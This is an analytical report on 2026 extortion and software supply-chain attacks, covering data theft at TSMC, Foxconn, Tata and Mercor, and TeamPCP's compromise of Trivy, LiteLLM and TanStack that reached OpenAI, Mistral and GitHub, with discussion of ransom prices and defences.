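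TSMC notified the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 12 November and confirmed that data on some current and former employees had appeared on an outside website. It said the data matched records held by a cloud provider. The company described the data as "unrelated to the company's operations or customer-related data" (Greig, 2026, *TSMC confirms employee data breach tied to cloud service provider*). TSMC did not name the provider, so outsiders can't tell how the thief got in or whether other clients lost data.

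Greig reports that the investigation found no TSMC systems were compromised, but TSMC said only that it had "currently" found no evidence of a compromise. According to The Tribune's *TSMC confirms employee data leak, hackers claim access to 46,000 records*, the company has not confirmed the number of records. TSMC had more than 90,000 employees at the end of 2025, but the 46,000 figure doesn't show what share of them the theft affected, because the data includes former staff and one person may have several records.

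### Why one demand was 350 times the other

Most reports describe the employee records as being offered to any buyer, which would explain the low price of 3 bitcoin, or a little over $4 per record. A fraudster won't pay more for bank details than a fraud is likely to bring in, whereas LockBit wanted a single, very rich company to pay for its silence. Cybernews' *Chip giant TSMC, hot target for identity theft, confirms data breach* describes the price as a ransom, and the threat to leak the data did put some pressure on TSMC.

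The $70 million demand was about 12 times the median demand on the largest companies in Sophos's 2026 survey. LockBit probably based it on TSMC's wealth, since Kinmax is far smaller. Vumetric's *TSMC denies LockBit hack as ransomware gang demands $70 million* (2023) predicted that the victim would ignore the demand because of this mismatch. TSMC could have afforded to pay, but it had little reason to pay for a supplier's default settings. If the attackers had working logins, TSMC could have changed them well before the August deadline. A ransomware group loses nothing by starting with an absurdly high figure, and listing a famous company on its leak site brings it publicity.

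### Apple and Tesla documents from Tata Electronics

Tata Electronics makes about a third of the iPhones made in India. In June 2026 a group called World Leaks published more than 200,000 files, totalling over 630 gigabytes, that it said it had stolen from the company. World Leaks is widely believed to be the successor to the ransomware group Hunters International, and it relies on stealing data rather than encrypting it, according to ThaiCERT's *Tata Electronics Confirms Cyberattack After World Leaks Claims Theft*.

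Tata confirmed an incident on some of its systems but did not explain how the attackers got in or confirm what they took. A source told Reuters that Tata had received a ransom demand for an unknown amount (Vengattil, Kalra and Shah, *India's Tata Electronics hit by cyber breach*). The files had been online since at least 10 June, so Tata probably didn't pay.

Reuters could not verify the files, but two security researchers reviewed them. A 52-page document with Apple's markings appeared to set out inspection standards for iPhone circuit board components. A different document appeared to contain drawings for Tesla's revised Model 3, and one folder's label apparently referred to charging-port parts for an upgraded Model Y. The files also included emails and copies of employees' passports.

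A search of the files for "Apple" returned only 181 files and folders. The search doesn't measure Apple's losses, because a folder can hold many documents and some may not have Apple in their names. But it does suggest that the total of 630 gigabytes is a poor measure of how much confidential customer material leaked.

### Foxconn's server documents and personnel records

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, also builds AI servers. Two groups tried to extort it in 2026, and they claimed to have stolen very different files.

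In May the ransomware group Nitrogen claimed to have taken more than 11 million files, or 8 terabytes, from Foxconn. The company confirmed a cyberattack on its North American factories that had interrupted production, but would not confirm that the attackers had stolen customer data, according to Techzine's *Foxconn attackers allegedly obtained Apple and Nvidia data*. The amount of any ransom demand is not public.

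AppleInsider examined a sample that included more than 30 confidential Apple documents and judged them genuine. Some were drawings of server parts dated as recently as March 2026. The sample also contained documents about the hardware used to train and run AI models:

- For Nvidia, specifications for making and handling circuit boards, and files on its HGX systems, which combine eight AI chips, and on the computing trays of its GB200 and GB300 servers.
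- For AMD, technical specifications for a board that carries its MI300X AI chips.
- For Google, a test document for a server component.
- For Intel, documents on debugging the processors in some of Apple's older servers.

The sample doesn't prove that Nitrogen had 8 terabytes of such material. Clubic's *Foxconn piraté* reports that an initial review found some of the Google files consistent with the group's claims, but did not confirm that the group had as much material on Apple, Dell and Nvidia as it claimed.

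On 29 November a new group called WhiteArmor listed Foxconn on its leak site, demanded $15 million in bitcoin and threatened to publish the company's files on 19 December. Foxconn confirmed that someone had compromised its servers and said it had fixed the vulnerabilities, which suggests that the attackers exploited a software flaw. It didn't say how they got in or confirm what data they took (Cybernews' *Foxconn confirms cyberattack as hackers demand $15 million to keep data private*).

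Reports differ on the amount of data. BleepingComputer gave it as 55 gigabytes, while the site BreachNews found a figure of 12 gigabytes in the group's original listing. Both reported 30,120 files. Infobae's *Foxconn, que fabrica productos de Apple, confirmó un ciberataque* (2026) reproduces the group's inventory, which nobody has independently verified. It lists records of 205,512 job applicants and 1,546 employees, as well as supplier records, factory access logs and bidding data, but no customers' designs.

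WhiteArmor's demand works out to about $72 for each applicant and employee, roughly 17 times the price per record in the TSMC sale. The comparison is inexact because WhiteArmor also claimed to have business records, and the TSMC data included bank details. But both groups were mainly offering personal data, so the gap supports the idea that criminals charge a rich victim much more per record for silence than they charge other criminals for the data.

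In an earlier case, in 2020, attackers encrypted systems at Foxconn's factory in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, and demanded $34.5 million. Foxconn refused to pay and described the stolen files as ordinary business documents and reports on internal processes, according to WinFuture's *Foxconn wurde von Ransomware getroffen und verweigert Zahlung*.

### AMD and the six cases compared

In June 2022 the group RansomHouse claimed to have 450 gigabytes of data from the chip designer AMD and blamed employees' simple passwords. AMD said it was investigating. RansomHouse told BleepingComputer that it had not asked AMD for a ransom because selling the data would be more worthwhile. That would make sense only if it expected a buyer to value the files more than AMD did, or thought AMD would refuse to pay.

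| Case | Entry route | Attackers' claim | What the company confirmed | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, June 2022 | Simple passwords, according to RansomHouse | 450 GB | An investigation | None made to AMD, according to the group | Group said it would sell the data |
| Kinmax, June 2023 | Test environment; method not disclosed | TSMC network entry points and logins | Theft of installation settings | $70 million | TSMC suspended data exchange; no reported payment |
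| Foxconn, May 2026 | Not disclosed | Over 11 million files, 8 TB | A cyberattack, but not the theft of customer data | Not public | Group released samples |
| Tata Electronics, June 2026 | Not disclosed | Over 200,000 files, 630 GB | An incident on some systems | Amount unknown | Group published the files |
| TSMC employee records, November 2026 | Data matched a cloud provider's records; method unknown | 46,000 records, 6.9 GB | Exposure of some current and former employees' data | 3 bitcoin | Deadline for a sale passed |
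| Foxconn, November–December 2026 | Not disclosed; Foxconn fixed vulnerabilities | 30,120 files, 12 or 55 GB | Compromised servers, but not what was taken | $15 million | Threat to publish on 19 December |

### Whether the files would help a rival make chips

To copy an advanced chip, a manufacturer would need both its circuit layout and a process that can produce it. Designers draw the layout to fit one manufacturer's process, so another manufacturer would have to adapt it. The process consists of materials, machine settings and measurements for hundreds of steps, which engineers tune to their own equipment. Foxconn and Tata assemble finished chips into products, which requires neither the layout nor the process. A rival couldn't learn how to make an advanced chip from the Foxconn and Tata files that reviewers have described.

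TSMC took disciplinary and legal action against employees for illegally obtaining data on its 2-nanometre technology in 2025, Taiwan News reported. The process was its most advanced and had not yet entered mass production. An extortion crew that copies files in bulk is probably less likely to recognise which documents matter than an insider who works with the process.

Such secrets would also be hard for a criminal to sell. Besides TSMC, only Intel, Samsung and the Japanese company Rapidus were developing 2-nanometre chips, according to Asianet Newsable, and any of them would risk prosecution and lawsuits by buying stolen files. A manufacturer with older technology might still learn from the files, but it would need suitable machines and experienced engineers to use them. Taiwan has accused the Chinese chipmaker SMIC of secretly recruiting such engineers, which suggests that rivals value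 engineers' knowledge of a process as well as documents about it.

AppleInsider wrote that the stolen Apple files would be of little use to anyone without an Apple server, because they mostly cover things like rack dimensions, airflow and approved colours. It thought rival AI companies might copy Apple's designs if Nitrogen also had the board layouts of Apple's newer servers. Techzine also doubted that the stolen files would be usable elsewhere, and noted that companies like Apple and Nvidia have an incentive to show a supplier only what it needs. These are journalists' assessments, and a hardware engineer with the full set of files might find more of use in them.

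The Nvidia and AMD files may have more practical value than the Apple ones, because many companies own servers with those chips. Specifications for making and handling the boards could help an unauthorised repairer, or save a competing server maker some trial and error. But a company that copied an Nvidia board would still need Nvidia's chips.

### Finding security flaws and deceiving staff

Hardware documents can also help an attacker look for flaws in firmware, the software built into a device. The Intel documents in the Foxconn sample describe security layers and JTAG, an interface engineers use to test and control chips on a circuit board. An attacker could use them to look for a debugging function the manufacturer left open or a way around a security check. JTAG normally requires physical access to the machine, so the documents would be most useful to someone who could handle a server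 in a warehouse, repair shop or data centre. An attacker would need to do more research before exploiting them, whereas criminals could use Nvidia's leaked signing certificates immediately.

Personal data is easier to exploit. 聯合新聞網 warns that the TSMC records could lead to identity theft, financial fraud and targeted attacks. Scattered Spider collects similar details before it phones a help desk. An engineer may also trust a message that includes their correct bank details. Although the records contain nothing about chips, a buyer who paid $200,000 for them might use them to reach files worth far more.

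If WhiteArmor has Foxconn's supplier and bidding records, a criminal could use them to learn which supplier won a contract, then pose as that supplier and ask Foxconn to send payments to a new bank account. The people in the stolen records can't easily change their ID numbers or dates of birth, so a help desk that accepts these details as proof of identity could remain vulnerable for years.

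## The malicious LiteLLM release and the theft from Mercor

In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP carried out a software supply-chain attack, in which criminals plant malicious code in software that their targets install. The group tampered with LiteLLM, among other programs. LiteLLM is a free library that connects other software to more than 100 AI models. About a week later Mercor, a start-up that produces training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach, and extortionists claimed to have four terabytes of its files.

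### TeamPCP

TeamPCP became widely known in late 2025. It broke into badly configured cloud servers to steal data and mine cryptocurrency, and then began attacking the tools that programmers share. It would steal a programmer's credentials, use them to publish a malicious version of that programmer's tool, and collect the credentials of everyone who installed it. Some of those people published tools of their own, which gave the group its next targets.

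Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that TeamPCP is a community of individually skilled people rather than a structured crew. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security doesn't consider them especially sophisticated, but thinks they were dangerous because they quickly used other people's published exploits and malware ideas, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). For example, they copied Shai-Hulud, a worm that had spread through more than 180 JavaScript packages in September 2025. Eriksen says there is no evidence that TeamPCP created the original worm, though news reports often credit them with it.

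### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Many software companies use an automated pipeline to test new code, scan it for flaws and publish it. The pipeline needs credentials to publish anything, and a malicious program that runs inside it may be able to read them. TeamPCP exploited this twice in a row:

1. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the GitHub automation of Trivy, a free security scanner owned by Aqua Security, and stole a privileged access token.
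2. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some.
3. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a component that runs Trivy in pipelines, so that the labels led to malicious code.
4. LiteLLM's pipeline ran the malicious Trivy during a security scan, and the malware copied the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.
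5. On 24 March the attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python software.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) is the source for the first three steps. The third step was hard to notice because a pipeline that requested an old, trusted version by its label received the malicious code instead. The malware ran first and then started the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua caught the attack after about three hours, though one altered component remained a risk until the next morning. The attackers got back in on 22 March and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

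LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer identified three weaknesses in their own pipeline (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). Every step shared one environment, the publishing credentials didn't expire, and the pipeline didn't require a specific version of Trivy. The security scan didn't need the publishing credentials, and if LiteLLM had kept them separate, a malicious version of Trivy could have run without giving the attackers access to PyPI.

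LiteLLM said only that it "believes" the attack began with Trivy, and it hired Mandiant to check. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an advisory from the group that maintains Python's packaging tools describes the same sequence. The evidence against TeamPCP was weaker at first. The malware in Trivy contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", which Aqua conceded someone else could have added, but the code also resembled the group's earlier tools. Police have since charged two alleged members.

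### Forty minutes on PyPI

PyPI blocked the malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, about 40 minutes after they became available at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM advised users to treat any installation up to 16:00 UTC that day as suspect. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* dates the incident to 27 March, but that was the day someone published malicious versions of a different package, made by the telecoms company Telnyx.

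The research company FutureSearch was the first to report the malicious LiteLLM release to PyPI. Its account, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), describes how hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion of the incident with spam.

Forty minutes was long enough for the malicious release to reach many companies. Programmers and automated systems download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to the security company Snyk. Even at one million a day, there would have been about 28,000 downloads in 40 minutes, although many would have been repeats or requests for an older version.

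The malware looked for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials, including API keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever any Python program started on the computer, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. Some victims probably didn't know they had LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically.

Two precautions would have stopped most of the damage. The first is to specify the exact version of every component, which protected companies that used LiteLLM's official ready-made package. This works only if the specification can't change, as the redirected labels at Trivy showed. The second is to wait before installing new releases. In July 2026 GitHub added a three-day delay to its automatic update tool, much longer than the malicious versions of LiteLLM or Trivy were available. A delay helps only if someone examines new releases in the meantime,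 and it also holds back urgent security fixes unless the company exempts them.

### What Mercor does and what it confirmed

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other specialists to produce data that improves AI models. It was three years old at the time of the attack, and investors had valued it at $10 billion. It hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*.

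By 1 April Mercor had confirmed a security incident connected with LiteLLM. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the campaign had harmed it. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected, and said it had contained the incident and hired outside investigators. It did not say what the thieves had taken or answer Nolan's specific questions about the extortionists' claims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

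Those claims came from a group using the name Lapsus$, which put the data up for auction. According to BeyondMachines, the listing included:

- 939 gigabytes of source code
- a 211-gigabyte user database with résumés and personal details
- 3 terabytes of stored files, mainly video interviews and identity documents
- data from Mercor's private network.

Nearly three-quarters of the total would therefore be videos and identity documents. Their theft is serious for the people in them, but the headline figure of four terabytes does not show how much of its customers' secret information Mercor lost. TechCrunch reviewed a sample that appeared to contain Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The sample suggests that the group had some of Mercor's data, but not that it had all four terabytes.

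The group later claimed to have sold everything to Chinese companies, according to Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches*. Nobody has corroborated the sale. The group might have made the claim to save face after failing to find a buyer, and even if the sale happened, it could have kept a copy.

### The two groups

Mercor's confirmation connects the breach to LiteLLM and the sample connects some of the data to Lapsus$, but the link between TeamPCP and Lapsus$ is less certain. Researchers at the security company Wiz believed that TeamPCP had recently begun to work with Lapsus$ and with ransomware groups. TeamPCP had announced that it wanted such partners for large-scale extortion of companies. But SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* noted that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. Lapsus$ could have received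 Mercor's credentials from TeamPCP as a partner, bought them, or bought the files after someone else had stolen them.

The name doesn't establish who these people were either, because others have used it since the original group went quiet in 2022.

Hudson Rock, which sells information about stolen credentials, has tried to reconstruct the break-in. It found Mercor's keys for Anthropic's models and for project-management and monitoring services among the files the malware captured. It concluded that the attackers had "likely" used such credentials to move further into Mercor's systems. That is plausible, but finding a key among stolen files doesn't show that anyone used it. Hudson Rock also wrote that the keys gave administrative access to Mercor's AI models. That is an exaggeration if they were ordinary API keys, which let a thief use the models but not copy or change them.

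### Why a supplier's files matter to AI developers

A developer that wants its model to give better medical answers might pay doctors to write difficult questions and grade the model's replies. The developer has to tell them what to ask about and what counts as a good answer. For example, it might require a reply about chest pain to recommend emergency care and not name a diagnosis with certainty.

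A competitor could learn from such instructions which abilities the developer is trying to improve, where it thinks its model is weak, and how it measures progress. If it also had the questions and grades, it could train its own model on work that someone else had paid for. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human* described this loss of competitive advantage as the customers' biggest worry. Unlike model weights, the files wouldn't give a thief a working model, and they would lose value as the developer moved on to other problems.

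Nobody has publicly shown that any developer's instructions or grading criteria leaked from Mercor. Nolan mentions only "unconfirmed reports" that the breach exposed customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. Futurism considers it very likely that the theft exposed sensitive information about the customers, but it infers this from the same sample, and published descriptions of that sample don't mention any customer's criteria. Slack messages and support tickets could still reveal a lot about a project. Lawsuits against Mercor say the breach also included screenshots of contractors' computers, which could reveal a lot too because they would often show the task itself.

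Suppliers like Mercor are attractive targets because they work for several competing developers at once. A thief who gets into one supplier might learn about projects at all of those developers without breaching the developers' own systems. Developers can't keep their instructions from a supplier, since thousands of contractors need to read them. But they can limit the damage by having contractors work inside the developers' systems, dividing a project among several suppliers, and requiring each supplier to delete the material once the work is finished.

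### Meta's pause and the lawsuits

Meta confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that it had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated the breach. The pause was serious for a company with a few very large customers, and it could cost Mercor more than a ransom.

Contractors also sued Mercor, which faced at least seven proposed class actions by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and the screenshots. Hudson Rock cites reports that the stolen database also contained the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors.

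Some of the complaints concern what Mercor did before the theft. One plaintiff accuses it of illegally sharing applicants' background checks with its partners. Others say it used recorded interviews to train AI models and trained its clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. Mercor called the claims speculative and said it would contest them. No settlement or ruling appears to have followed yet.

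### Stealing first and choosing victims later

Mercor was one of many companies whose credentials the malware collected. On 12 August 2026, the security company CloudSEK (2026) said it had linked more than 2,500 organisations to the LiteLLM incident, including Nvidia, Cisco, Samsung and Amazon's cloud business.

CloudSEK got the figure by checking files that the malware had captured for signs of whose computers they came from. A match means that an organisation's credentials may have been exposed, not that anyone used them, so the figure is not a count of victims. CloudSEK also mentioned 434,000 software pipelines in its announcement, but told The Hacker News that this was the number of files.

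Hudson Rock corroborated CloudSEK's finding, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data belonging to some of the…*, but it worked from an archive of 433,909 files, so the two companies probably analysed the same material. Hudson Rock matched the files to 2,488 business domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Australian police give a lower estimate for the whole campaign of more than 1,000 organisations, and put the number of stolen credentials at over 500,000.

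Far fewer organisations are known to have suffered a further attack. Hudson Rock describes six prominent cases:

| Organisation | Reported consequence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 91.7 GB of compressed data stolen from a cloud account | Finding by the EU's cybersecurity service |
| Telnyx | Malicious versions of its software on PyPI | Confirmed by Telnyx, which said its platform and customer data were safe |
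| Cisco | Source code stolen | BleepingComputer report |
| Mercor | 4 TB stolen | Breach confirmed; amount claimed by Lapsus$ |
| Guesty (property management software) | 700 GB stolen | Claim by the ransomware group Vect |
| S&P Global (financial data) | 250 GB stolen | Claim by Vect |

TeamPCP's malware collected credentials from whoever installed the software, so the criminals did not have to choose any of these organisations in advance and could decide afterwards which credentials were worth using. In a press conference transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), an Australian police commander said they could sell the access to another group, steal data, or lock the victim's systems for ransom.

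CL0P's campaigns against file-transfer products also hit many companies before any negotiation began, but CL0P copied files directly. TeamPCP first collected keys, which someone then had to use before the victims replaced them. A small group can't search thousands of companies in a few days, so it has reason to start with those likely to hold valuable secrets or to sell the remaining keys to others. TeamPCP also bought access. In May, around the time it attacked GitHub, it offered a $1,000 prize for the largest supply-chain attack using its worm and said it would pay much more for useful access that contestants found.

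Some of TeamPCP's members may have earned little from this. Its self-described spokesperson, who calls himself Ellis, told KrebsOnSecurity that he had made about $20,000 in total and had left just before the LiteLLM attack. The FBI calls him the group's alleged leader. Police arrested Ellis, who is 21, and another man in Western Australia on 26 August, and charged Ellis with handling criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more. The two men faced 14 charges between them, and Computer Crime Research Center's *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group* (2026) reported that their next hearing was due on 18 September.

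The stolen credentials remain dangerous despite the arrests, because other people have copies. In July the FBI warned that criminals would probably use them long after the original theft. The researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys in August, nearly five months after the attack, and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

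## The theft of internal code from OpenAI, Mistral and GitHub

In May 2026, less than two months after the LiteLLM attack, TeamPCP tampered with TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. The malicious code reached the AI developers OpenAI and Mistral and led to a break-in at the code-hosting service GitHub a week later. OpenAI reported losing some credentials, and GitHub lost about 3,800 internal code repositories. TeamPCP offered to sell GitHub's files for at least $50,000 and a set of Mistral's for $25,000.

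### How the malicious packages spread

On 11 May, attackers ran their own code inside the automated system that publishes TanStack's releases. Within six minutes, the system had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, according to Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code*. An outside researcher noticed within 26 minutes, and TanStack's maintainers marked the versions as unsafe within the hour, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*.

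The packages contained a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which copied credentials from the computers it ran on. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket had followed the worm since 29 April and suspected TeamPCP was behind it. The worm automated the method TeamPCP had used with Trivy and LiteLLM. On any developer's machine or build system that installed a malicious version, it looked for credentials for publishing other packages and used them to release malicious versions of those packages. Mistral's packages were among the next infected, hours after TanStack's.

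The credentials on these computers often give access to private code as well. A repository holds a project's files and their history. Developers routinely copy whole repositories to their own machines, so their tools store an access token or a cryptographic key. As with the stolen Drift tokens, a thief can use one without logging in. Many software companies also let engineers read far more code than they work on, so one token may give access to thousands of repositories.

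Companies can restrict what each token can open and watch for an account that suddenly copies hundreds of repositories, which few developers need to do.

### OpenAI's two unprotected devices

The worm infected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers got into some internal repositories those employees could open. The company says the attackers copied "only limited credential material" and no other information or code.

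OpenAI also says it found no evidence that anyone had compromised its intellectual property, production systems or user data. These are the company's own findings. It hired an outside forensic firm, but its post doesn't name the firm or include the firm's report. A company can find no evidence of a theft because none took place or because its logs are incomplete, and outsiders can't tell which. TeamPCP advertised the Mistral and GitHub files within days but is not known to have offered any OpenAI code for sale, which gives OpenAI's account some support.

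The affected repositories contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI did not say whether the attackers had copied the certificates, but it replaced them all. It found no malware signed with them, whereas criminals were signing malware with Nvidia's certificates within weeks of the 2022 theft.

Mac users had until 12 June to update their apps. OpenAI waited a month to cancel the old certificate because cancelling it could stop people from opening apps they had just installed. Meanwhile, it blocked new notarisation, a check that macOS requires in addition to a signature. A fake app signed with the old certificate would therefore not run unless the user overrode the macOS warning.

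OpenAI was already introducing protections against this kind of attack after an earlier incident involving Axios, another shared JavaScript library. It was securing the credentials in its build systems, setting a minimum age for new packages and adding software to check where packages came from. The two infected devices did not yet have the new package settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

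That is believable for the minimum package age, because the researcher found the malware in less than half an hour. Checking a package's origin might have helped less, since these packages came from TanStack's real release system. A TeamPCP member known as "T" also recommended a minimum age when Erez Yalon asked how companies could protect themselves (Yalon, in *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*).

### What TeamPCP offered from Mistral

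The worm infected Mistral, a French AI developer, and published malicious versions of the packages that customers install to use its models. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the infection to one developer's device. Each malicious version stayed online for about three hours. The JavaScript versions didn't work because they referred to a missing file. The Python version worked only on Linux, where it stole credentials.

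A few days later TeamPCP offered to sell what it said were about 450 Mistral repositories, totalling 5 gigabytes. It asked for $25,000, said the price was negotiable and promised to sell to only one buyer. The group invited Mistral to be that buyer and threatened to publish the files if nobody bought them within a week.

The sellers and the company described the theft differently:

| Question | TeamPCP's description | Mistral's account |
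|---|---|---|
| What did the attackers reach? | Internal repositories from two Mistral collections | A "codebase management system" and, briefly, some customer packages |
| How important was the code? | Training, fine-tuning, testing and running models, including future projects | Not part of the core code repositories |
| What else did they reach? | No claim reported | Not its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments |

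TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that Mistral gave most of this account to BleepingComputer. Mistral's advisory doesn't mention stolen repositories and says only that the incident did not affect the company's "global infrastructure".

Both descriptions could be true. Mistral did not deny that the attackers had taken code, only that it was core code, and it did not explain what it counts as core. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reproduces the names of the 24 repositories in the listing. They include "mistral-inference-internal" and "mistral-finetune-internal", which sound close to the company's main work. Others, such as "pfizer-rfp-2025" and "cma-customer-care-internal", look like projects for particular customers. But a name shows little about what a repository holds, and the post included no samples.

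MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists Mistral's source code among TeamPCP's thefts. The catalogue relies on published reports, so the entry is not independent confirmation.

The files almost certainly did not include the weights of a large model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters fills 200 gigabytes, 40 times the size of the whole 5-gigabyte offer. The offer could hold at most 2.5 billion parameters, and only if it contained no code. None of the listed names refers to weights, and the sellers apparently did not mention any, though they had good reason to.

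No sale or leak of the files has come to light since. TeamPCP may have sold them privately, dropped the threat or never had everything it advertised. The threat was still credible. In April the security company Checkmarx had confirmed that a group using the name Lapsus$ had published 96 gigabytes of Checkmarx's data. Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Confirms LAPSUS$ Hackers Leaked Its Stolen GitHub Data* (2026) traces that theft to credentials stolen in TeamPCP's attack on Trivy.

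### The poisoned extension at GitHub

GitHub's attackers used a different piece of software, but the break-in appears to belong to the same campaign. The connection runs through Nx, a free toolkit for managing large software projects:

1. The TanStack attack compromised the computer of one of Nx's developers, and the attackers stole the developer's GitHub credentials.
2. On 18 May they used this access to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code.
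3. A GitHub employee's device installed the extension, which collected the credentials stored there.
4. The attackers used stolen credentials to copy GitHub's internal repositories.

The evidence for the first step is Nx's own account, reported in The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026), and GitHub has confirmed that the extension was Nx Console. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026) reports that malware on a computer infected through the extension seemed to match another attack attributed to TeamPCP. TeamPCP also claimed responsibility for the theft. Each piece of evidence has limits, but together they make a strong case.

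The malicious extension was available for about 18 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace and 36 minutes on another, OpenVSX, according to Windows Report's *GitHub Links Internal Repository Breach To TanStack Supply-Chain Attack*. GitHub detected the intrusion the same day and began replacing its most important credentials that night, so the attackers probably copied the repositories in a day or less. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) recommends that high-security organisations turn off automatic updates for editor extensions and permit only approved tools.

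TeamPCP claimed to have taken about 4,000 repositories, and later about 3,800. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) called the second figure "directionally consistent" with its findings but did not confirm the exact number. GitHub had no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' own repositories, but some of the internal ones contained customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations. GitHub promised a fuller report but does not seem to have published one.

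GitHub also replaced the key that signs updates for Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own computers. Administrators had to install the new key before they could receive further updates, and GitHub told them to expect security updates more often in the coming months. It didn't say why, but it may have expected people who had its code to look for flaws in it. Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, had played down that danger in 2022, when Lapsus$ stole its source code.

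The stolen files reportedly cover much of GitHub's business, including Copilot, its AI coding assistant, and CodeQL, which scans code for security flaws. Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included* suggests that a buyer could learn how Copilot instructs its models and which flaws CodeQL misses. The CodeQL files may give a buyer only a small advantage, because GitHub already publishes many of the tool's detection rules.

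### From $50,000 to an unsold listing

In its first advertisement, TeamPCP asked for at least $50,000. "As always, this is not a ransom," the group wrote, according to The Hacker News (2026). It said it would sell to a single buyer and then destroy its own copy, or leak everything for free if no buyer appeared. TeamPCP and the group using the Lapsus$ name then offered the files together for $95,000.

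It is unclear whether anyone was willing to pay that. The group told Yalon that $95,000 was the highest offer it had received, but a seller can invent an offer to encourage others. On 13 June Lapsus$ listed the repositories again, offering them to the highest bidder and threatening to release them publicly. If the earlier offer was real, either the sale had evidently fallen through or the sellers were breaking their promise to sell only once.

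Daily Security Review attributes the delay before the June listing to the time needed to sort and value so many repositories. A lack of buyers explains it at least as well, since the files had been on sale since May. No later sale or release is known.

### Why the prices were so low

TeamPCP's starting price for GitHub's files works out to about $13 per repository, and its price for Mistral's works out to about $56. Both total prices were below $150,000, the lowest quarterly median ransom that Coveware reported for 2026. The seller of TSMC's employee records asked for about four times TeamPCP's starting price for GitHub's files.

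One explanation is that few people can use such files. A rival company would run the same legal risks as a buyer of stolen chip secrets, and its engineers would have to adapt code written for someone else's systems. A criminal might buy the files to search for passwords and keys, but these stop working once the victim replaces them. Searching the code for unknown flaws takes skill and time, and may produce nothing.

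A buyer also can't be sure of being the only one, especially in GitHub's case, where two groups were involved in the sale. The threat to leak unsold files makes the code even harder to sell, because anyone who doesn't need it to stay secret can wait for the leak. The remaining buyers are rivals who want to keep an advantage to themselves, and the victim. The sellers seem to have had the victim in mind, which in practice makes the sale close to extortion, whatever the group calls it. They invited Mistral to bid, and T argued that GitHub would have offered as much as anyone else if it had wanted its code to remain private.

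The sellers were also in a hurry. In the same interview, published as a machine-translated transcript, T said the group wanted money "as quickly as possible" and had stopped encrypting files because theft paid the same for less work. Speaking only for himself, he said he expected to stop soon because of the risk of arrest. A seller who plans to quit has less reason to spend months looking for a better offer.

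The files may also have been worth little, and the Mistral listing included no samples, which would have made a careful buyer suspicious. The prices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They are only asking prices, and no completed sale has shown what anyone would pay.

### The victim's loss

An asking price at best reflects what a buyer might gain from the files. The victim also has to pay to investigate the break-in, replace credentials and help customers install new software. OpenAI faced such costs although nobody is known to have put its files on sale. Mistral could lose business for years if a competitor learned its training methods, even if the seller had received only $25,000. But if the stolen repositories were as unimportant as Mistral suggests, most of its loss may have been the cost of responding.

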